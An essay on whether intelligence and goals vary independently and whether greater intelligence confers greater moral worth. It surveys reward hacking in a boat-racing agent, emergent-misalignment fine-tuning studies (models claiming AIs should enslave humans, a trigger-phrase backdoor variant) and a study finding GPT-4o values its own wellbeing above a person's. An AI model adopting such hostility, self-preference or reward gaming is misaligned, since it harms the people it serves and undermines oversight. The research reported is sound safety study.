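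In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality, in which goals and intelligence are fully independent, and what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, in which final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. Against the Diagonality Thesis, she notes that standard theories of ideal agents leave open the utility function and beliefs about matters nobody can test, so two ideal agents could disagree forever. She thinks that goals depend partly on intelligence.

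One reason for the slant is that an agent frames its goals in terms of what it thinks the world contains. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the number of living things, and it knows only about plants and animals. Then it learns about viruses, frozen embryos and programs that copy themselves. Its goal doesn't settle whether these count, so learning about them forces it to decide.

A defender of strong orthogonality could say that the machine's goal might have included a rule for such cases all along. That is possible in principle, but the replaceable part would then be much bigger than a line of code, and nobody knows how to write it. The slant gives humans little reassurance in any case, because nothing about viruses or embryos pushes the machine's choices towards our interests. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a similar idea, that a machine's goals drift as it reflects and could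 settle at any of several stable points. Developers would then have to start the machine near a good one.

### What training does to goals

Current systems offer some evidence on whether ability and goals can vary independently. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Dung argues that they can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. More skill would have earned it more points without making finishing the race its goal.

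A boat game is a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real tasks no matter what reward it was trained on. Language models have much broader abilities, and some have changed their apparent attitude to people after a small amount of extra training.

Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further, on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for coherence and for how far they conflicted with human interests.

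On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some answers claimed that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

Two control models gave almost no misaligned answers. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, and the model seems to have responded to the deception. Another control model learned to comply with harmful requests but rarely volunteered hostility to humans. A model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared became hostile only when the phrase was present.

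In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports instead of code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a very small model with half a billion parameters showed the effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening that pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in a fine-tuned one. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the fine-tuned model. On this account, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and the bad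 code made it more likely to imitate an unpleasant one.

This supports a limited version of the orthogonality thesis, because the model's stated attitude to humans changed far more than its ability did. Fine-tuning may have slightly reduced its skill, but that can't explain the hostility, because the security-class model trained on identical code and stayed friendly. At GPT-4o's level of ability, then, the same underlying model can describe humans as people to help or as people to enslave, and switching between the two doesn't require a new estimate of human intelligence.

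It is much less clear whether those answers express final goals. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still harmless, and a system whose behavior shifts from one reply to the next is a poor example of an agent with a fixed purpose. GPT-4o is also far from superintelligent, so the experiment can't rule out that goals start to converge at some much higher level of intelligence.

Betley's team trained the model to do one bad thing, and it also took on a broadly bad character. This links some values to others, which the thesis allows, but it suggests that developers can't set each value separately. The characters they can produce most easily are probably those that people have already written about, including the machine that despises humanity. None of these experiments involved training a model to care only about counting sand, so they don't show whether that would be as easy.

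## Whether lower intelligence means lower worth

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could have almost any goal, but its developers might still give it the common view that more intelligent beings matter more, or it might pick up that view from human writing. People have long had power over creatures they consider less intelligent, and how they treat those creatures shows how far they follow this view.

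### Dogs and pigs

Dogs and pigs are each better than the other at some things. In *Who turns to the human?* (2021), Paula Pérez Fraga and colleagues gave pet pigs and pet dogs the same box with food inside. When the animals could open the box, the pigs got the food faster. When they couldn't, the dogs turned more to the person in the room, while the pigs kept trying.

Pigs and dogs still live very different lives. Many dogs sleep indoors and see a vet when they are ill. Farmers send well over a billion pigs to slaughter each year, most at about six months old, though a pig can live for fifteen years or more. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, call this unfair because farmed animals and companion animals have the same or very similar capacities. They assert the similarity without measuring it, but their argument needs only a rough similarity because the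 difference in treatment is so large.

People also treat dogs differently from country to country, although dogs have the same abilities everywhere. In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to ban the dog-meat trade from 2027. By then many more Koreans kept dogs as pets, although dogs were no more intelligent than before.

People tend to value an animal more if they think it has a richer mental life, but how they treat an animal also affects how rich they think its mental life is. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people played down the minds of animals they eat, apparently to feel better about eating them. They were more willing to deny that an animal can suffer if it counted as food than if it counted as a pet. So a low estimate of a pig's mind may partly result from how people treat pigs.

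Such estimates don't explain the whole difference either. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that people value some species less than others even after allowing for beliefs about intelligence and sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. This is speciesism, giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, note that psychologists have mostly studied how people favour humans over animals, and less how they favour some animals over others. The contrast between dogs and pigs is an example of the latter, and it shows that treatment doesn't simply follow estimated intelligence.

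### When the animal is the abler one

Humans and dogs differ in both species and intelligence, so a preference for saving the human could come from either difference. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues separated the two factors with a story about humans with cognitive impairments and unusually able chimpanzees. They recruited 296 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 250.

Some of the humans and chimpanzees in the story had lower mental capacity, with no self-awareness, sense of right and wrong, or ability to plan. The others had some language, some self-awareness and a basic moral sense. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then chose who should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine.

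| Human | Chimpanzee | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Higher | Higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Higher | Lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Lower | Higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

The share of participants who favoured the human fell by about 20 percentage points when the chimpanzee was the more able of the two, but two-thirds still chose the human. Some people might have doubted that the chimpanzee was as clever as the story said. The researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees lower than humans described as equally able, and the pattern was the same with them included.

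In a second experiment, some of the hypothetical chimpanzees had human-level abilities and others were well above that. Across the cases where the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53.3% of participants favoured the human, 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee and 17.8% thought either choice equally right. If a machine copied these attitudes, it would not look down on humans for being less intelligent. But it would share the participants' partiality towards humans only if it saw us as its own kind.

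Caviola and colleagues also asked what a non-human rescuer ought to do. They invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, with mental capacities as advanced as ours. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and another Atlan, 40.1% of participants said it should save the Atlan, 46.3% said it should toss a coin, and 13.6% said it should save the human. When the rescuer was human, 55.8% said it should save the human. Many people therefore think it is right for others, too, to put their own kind first. That view would allow a machine to put other machines first, whether or not they were cleverer than us.

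Children are less partial to humans than adults are. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults to imagine two sinking boats, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and to choose which one to save. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog as much as one human. They valued pigs less, but most still chose ten pigs over one human. The children probably didn't think ten pigs were more intelligent than a person.

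### What language models choose

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave the boat and medicine questions to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question 50 times.

A choice between the boats counts for log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the number of passengers on the fuller boat. Saving a human over one animal scores 1 point, over two animals 2 points, over ten about 4.3 and over a hundred about 7.6. Someone who always saves the human scores 14.97 in total.

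| | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| Lowest-scoring model (Qwen3) | 13.41 | 14.31 |
| Highest-scoring models | 14.97 | 14.97 |

The models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 animals. Wilks and colleagues reported that almost all adults do the same, but that claim seems too strong given an average of 9.89 against dogs.

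The models usually chose neither when the choice was between one dog and one pig, while both children and adults favoured the dog. But models weren't even-handed in every task. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals, the models usually complied for pigs, cows and chickens but refused about 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

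In the medicine dilemmas, when the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models chose the exact midpoint of the scale, which meant it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, five models favoured saving it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at the midpoint. Most of these models seem to give more weight to ability than to species, which is nearly the reverse of what people did.

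The researchers call this interpretation tentative. The questions emphasise mental capacity, and the models might have favoured a plainly irrelevant quality if the questions had emphasised that instead. The surveys were also probably in the training data, so the models might have learned which answers an ethicist would approve of. Every model gave the midpoint in all 50 answers to both equal-capacity questions, which looks more like applying a familiar principle than weighing two lives. There are also other reasons to save a human over a dog, such as a longer remaining life or children at home.

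### If the more capable being were a machine

A model that followed the rule "save the more capable" would save a superintelligent machine over a person. If greater ability is also why one human outweighs 100 dogs, one such machine might outweigh 100 people.

The rule would also rank people against each other. Six of the seven models favoured a more able human over a less able one, whereas 67.2% of the people in Caviola and colleagues' experiment said it was equally right to save either. Someone who accepts the rule because it ranks humans above dogs would also have to accept that it ranks a person with dementia lower than other people.

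However, the models' answers also fit a different rule, which ranks every being with some self-awareness and moral sense above every being with neither, and treats all beings in the higher group as equals. The less able beings in the medicine dilemmas had neither capacity, and the abler ones had some of both. This rule would favour the abler chimpanzee over the less able human but would rank a healthy adult and a superintelligent machine equally. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would have to ask the models about beings well above the human level, as Caviola and colleagues asked people. Jotautaitė and colleagues didn't do this, and none of their rescue questions involved a machine.

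A machine's life may also be harder to end. If an identical copy is running elsewhere, very little might be lost if a rescuer let its computer burn, whereas a person in the same building has no copy.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different lives, including a model's own wellbeing. They described two states of the world, such as different numbers of people from two countries being alive, and made the model choose one. They repeated each question with the options in both orders. From thousands of such choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. They then fitted a curve for each group of people:

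U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how steeply the utility rises with the number, and b depends on which group it is. If two groups have the same a, the two utilities are equal when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

This ratio is the exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The rankings stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, wording or labels of the questions, or placed the questions among unrelated software tasks.

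The size of the exchange rate is less reliable than the ranking, because it also depends on a, which measures how strongly the model's preferences respond to the number of lives. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States. If a is 0.2, the formula gives an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. If a is 1, the rate is about 1.6 to one. A high rate can therefore come from a small preference for one country combined with a very weak response to the number of lives.

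The questions also had no option for rating lives as equal, so a model that breaks ties the same way every time will seem to have a strong preference. Someone who must choose between a blue mug and an otherwise identical white one may always take the blue one without thinking it worth ten white ones. Jotautaitė and colleagues did offer a midpoint, and every model used it when comparing humans and chimpanzees of equal capacity.

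Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such rankings influence anything else a model does. They first confirmed that seven newer models consistently ranked human and animal lives, and policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The promised outcome varied between ones the model had ranked high and ones it had ranked low.

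None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed reliably better writing for outcomes the model had ranked highly, although a model that wanted those outcomes should have written better for them. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. Telling the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect extra effort.

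This is good evidence against treating the exchange rates as goals the models pursue. It's weaker evidence about what a model would do if it ran an ambulance service, where choosing between lives would be the task itself rather than a reward for doing another task well. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so the promised outcome sometimes affected their work.

### Beings who stand to us as we stand to animals

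Surveys can't settle whether a more intelligent being would be right to put itself first. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starting from a view about animals that he didn't entirely accept. Caviola et al. (2020) summarise the view this way: animals matter, but we may weigh harms to some against benefits to others, while people have rights that rule out such trade-offs. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, call it the hybrid view. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five, though few people would say the same of killing one patient to save five others.

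Nozick noticed that the view allows for beings who rank above us. Perhaps the rule against sacrificing a person protects us only from other people, and beings as far above us as we are above animals could sacrifice us for their own good. He imagined visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more. The visitors say that they may sacrifice humans and that anyone who reaches the last stage can see this, but that they can't explain the reason to us.

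We would have trouble checking that claim if we couldn't follow moral reasoning at the later stages. But Nozick also pointed out that later stages need not be better. A person has to pass through adulthood to reach senility, but that doesn't make senility better than adulthood. The visitors' greater ability in other fields would give us some reason to take them seriously, but they would also have a stake in the answer.

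Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the argument against speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), starts from the claim that any being that can feel pain or pleasure has an interest in avoiding pain. Hagendorff and colleagues, who include Singer, argue that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. A dog's toothache therefore matters as much as a professor's if it is equally bad. This doesn't mean treating the dog and the professor identically, because some of their interests differ. For example, only the professor has an interest in a pension.

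Intelligence can still matter on this view, since it changes what someone has to lose. A person halfway through writing a book loses something by dying that a dog doesn't. But greater intelligence doesn't by itself make pain count for more. A superintelligent machine that felt nothing would have no interests to weigh against even a dog's toothache.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

Other philosophers think that some beings have higher moral status than others, so that their interests count for more or have stronger protection. Suppose a dog has 1 unit of whatever mental capacity matters, a human 10 and a machine 100. If status is proportional to capacity, the machine has ten times the human's status, and the human has ten times the dog's. If instead everyone above a threshold of 5 has equal status, the human and the machine are equals and the dog ranks below both.

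In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that anyone who can act for reasons and answer to others for their actions has the full moral status of a person. On this threshold view, someone who does these things better has no higher status, much as a professor of politics gets no more votes than any other citizen.

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) combines the two approaches. The wrongness of killing a being below the threshold of personhood depends on how much value its future would have held and how closely its present mind is connected to that future. Killing any person is equally wrong, because all persons deserve the same respect. On this account, a superintelligent machine that qualified as a person would be the equal of humans who deserve that respect.

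Thomas Douglas took the idea of a higher status more seriously in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013). If improving a chimpanzee's mind could raise its status to that of a person, it's hard to see why further improvements could never raise anyone's status. A defender of the threshold has to say what is special about that point. Buchanan answers that people past it can hold each other to account, which seems a better reason than any score on an intelligence test. But this doesn't rule out a higher threshold, which a machine might claim to have found.

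Both kinds of theory have difficulty with humans who lack these capacities. Caviola et al. (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, note that people still give humans with severe cognitive disability or advanced dementia a much higher status than animals. A philosopher can protect these humans by counting species membership or relationships, but then status doesn't depend on capacities alone. If humans owe something to members of their community who can't reason, a machine raised in that community might likewise owe something to humans.

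### Digital minds with stronger claims

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, argues that digital minds could have stronger claims on resources than humans even if both have equal moral status. A digital mind might be cheaper to keep alive than a human, run much faster, or feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources a super-beneficiary. The idea is related to Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gains so much from everything it consumes that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

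Suppose one year of electricity for a digital mind costs as much as one year of food and shelter for a person, but the digital mind experiences 1,000 years in that time. If both are equally happy, the same money buys 1,000 times as much happy life for the digital mind. Anyone who wants the most total happiness would spend nearly all of the money on the digital mind, even though they give every happy moment equal weight.

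This argument doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. Vinge's dog, which thinks a million times faster than a normal dog, would have an even stronger claim than the digital mind in the example, provided it was conscious and content and cost no more to run. An intelligent machine with no experiences would have no such claim.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider digital minds with a higher moral status than ours, but they don't conclude that humans should give up everything. If future wealth is large enough, humans could live very well on 0.01% of it and leave 99.99% for digital minds. Someone who cares only about total well-being would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this split. The same would be true of most humans if they couldn't use the extra wealth anyway. The proposal depends on somebody keeping to the agreement, which humans might have no power to enforce.

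### The kindly treated dog

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets wouldn't be lucky, even if the machines were kind.

The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does. A dog allowed to roam the house is still subject to its owner's decisions, because the owner could shut the door tomorrow. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would have the same kind of power over humanity, and that people would try to please it in case it changed its mind.

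Sparrow considers whether the machine could ask people what they want and then do it, like a good civil service. Citizens can be free under a government if they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow thinks a guarantee that the machine will never want to harm us isn't enough either, since it could still harm us if it wanted to. Only a machine that couldn't act against our interests would leave us free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

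The best reply is that this standard would make almost nobody free. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues, against Pettit's theory, that a large enough group of citizens always has the power to interfere with anyone else. An army could usually seize the government too. If people in a democracy are free anyway, it must be partly because their neighbours and soldiers are very unlikely to act together against them. A machine with reliably good motives might leave people free in the same way.

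Sparrow could answer that neighbours and soldiers have to persuade one another before they act, which gives their victims time to object or join forces, while a single machine could act as soon as its goals changed. That difference is real, but it makes domination depend on how secure people are. A machine would dominate people less if they had good reason to trust its motives and it needed agreement from other machines and from people before acting.

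Sparrow also allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to agree to become an AI's pets. A dying patient might be tempted to accept a benevolent master in return for a cure for every disease. But the patient would be giving up her liberty. A kind owner may neuter a dog, choose where it lives and decide when a vet should end its life, and few people think the dog has a complaint about its liberty. A person treated with the same kindness would have one, because she has plans of her own and can understand that someone else has the power to cancel them.
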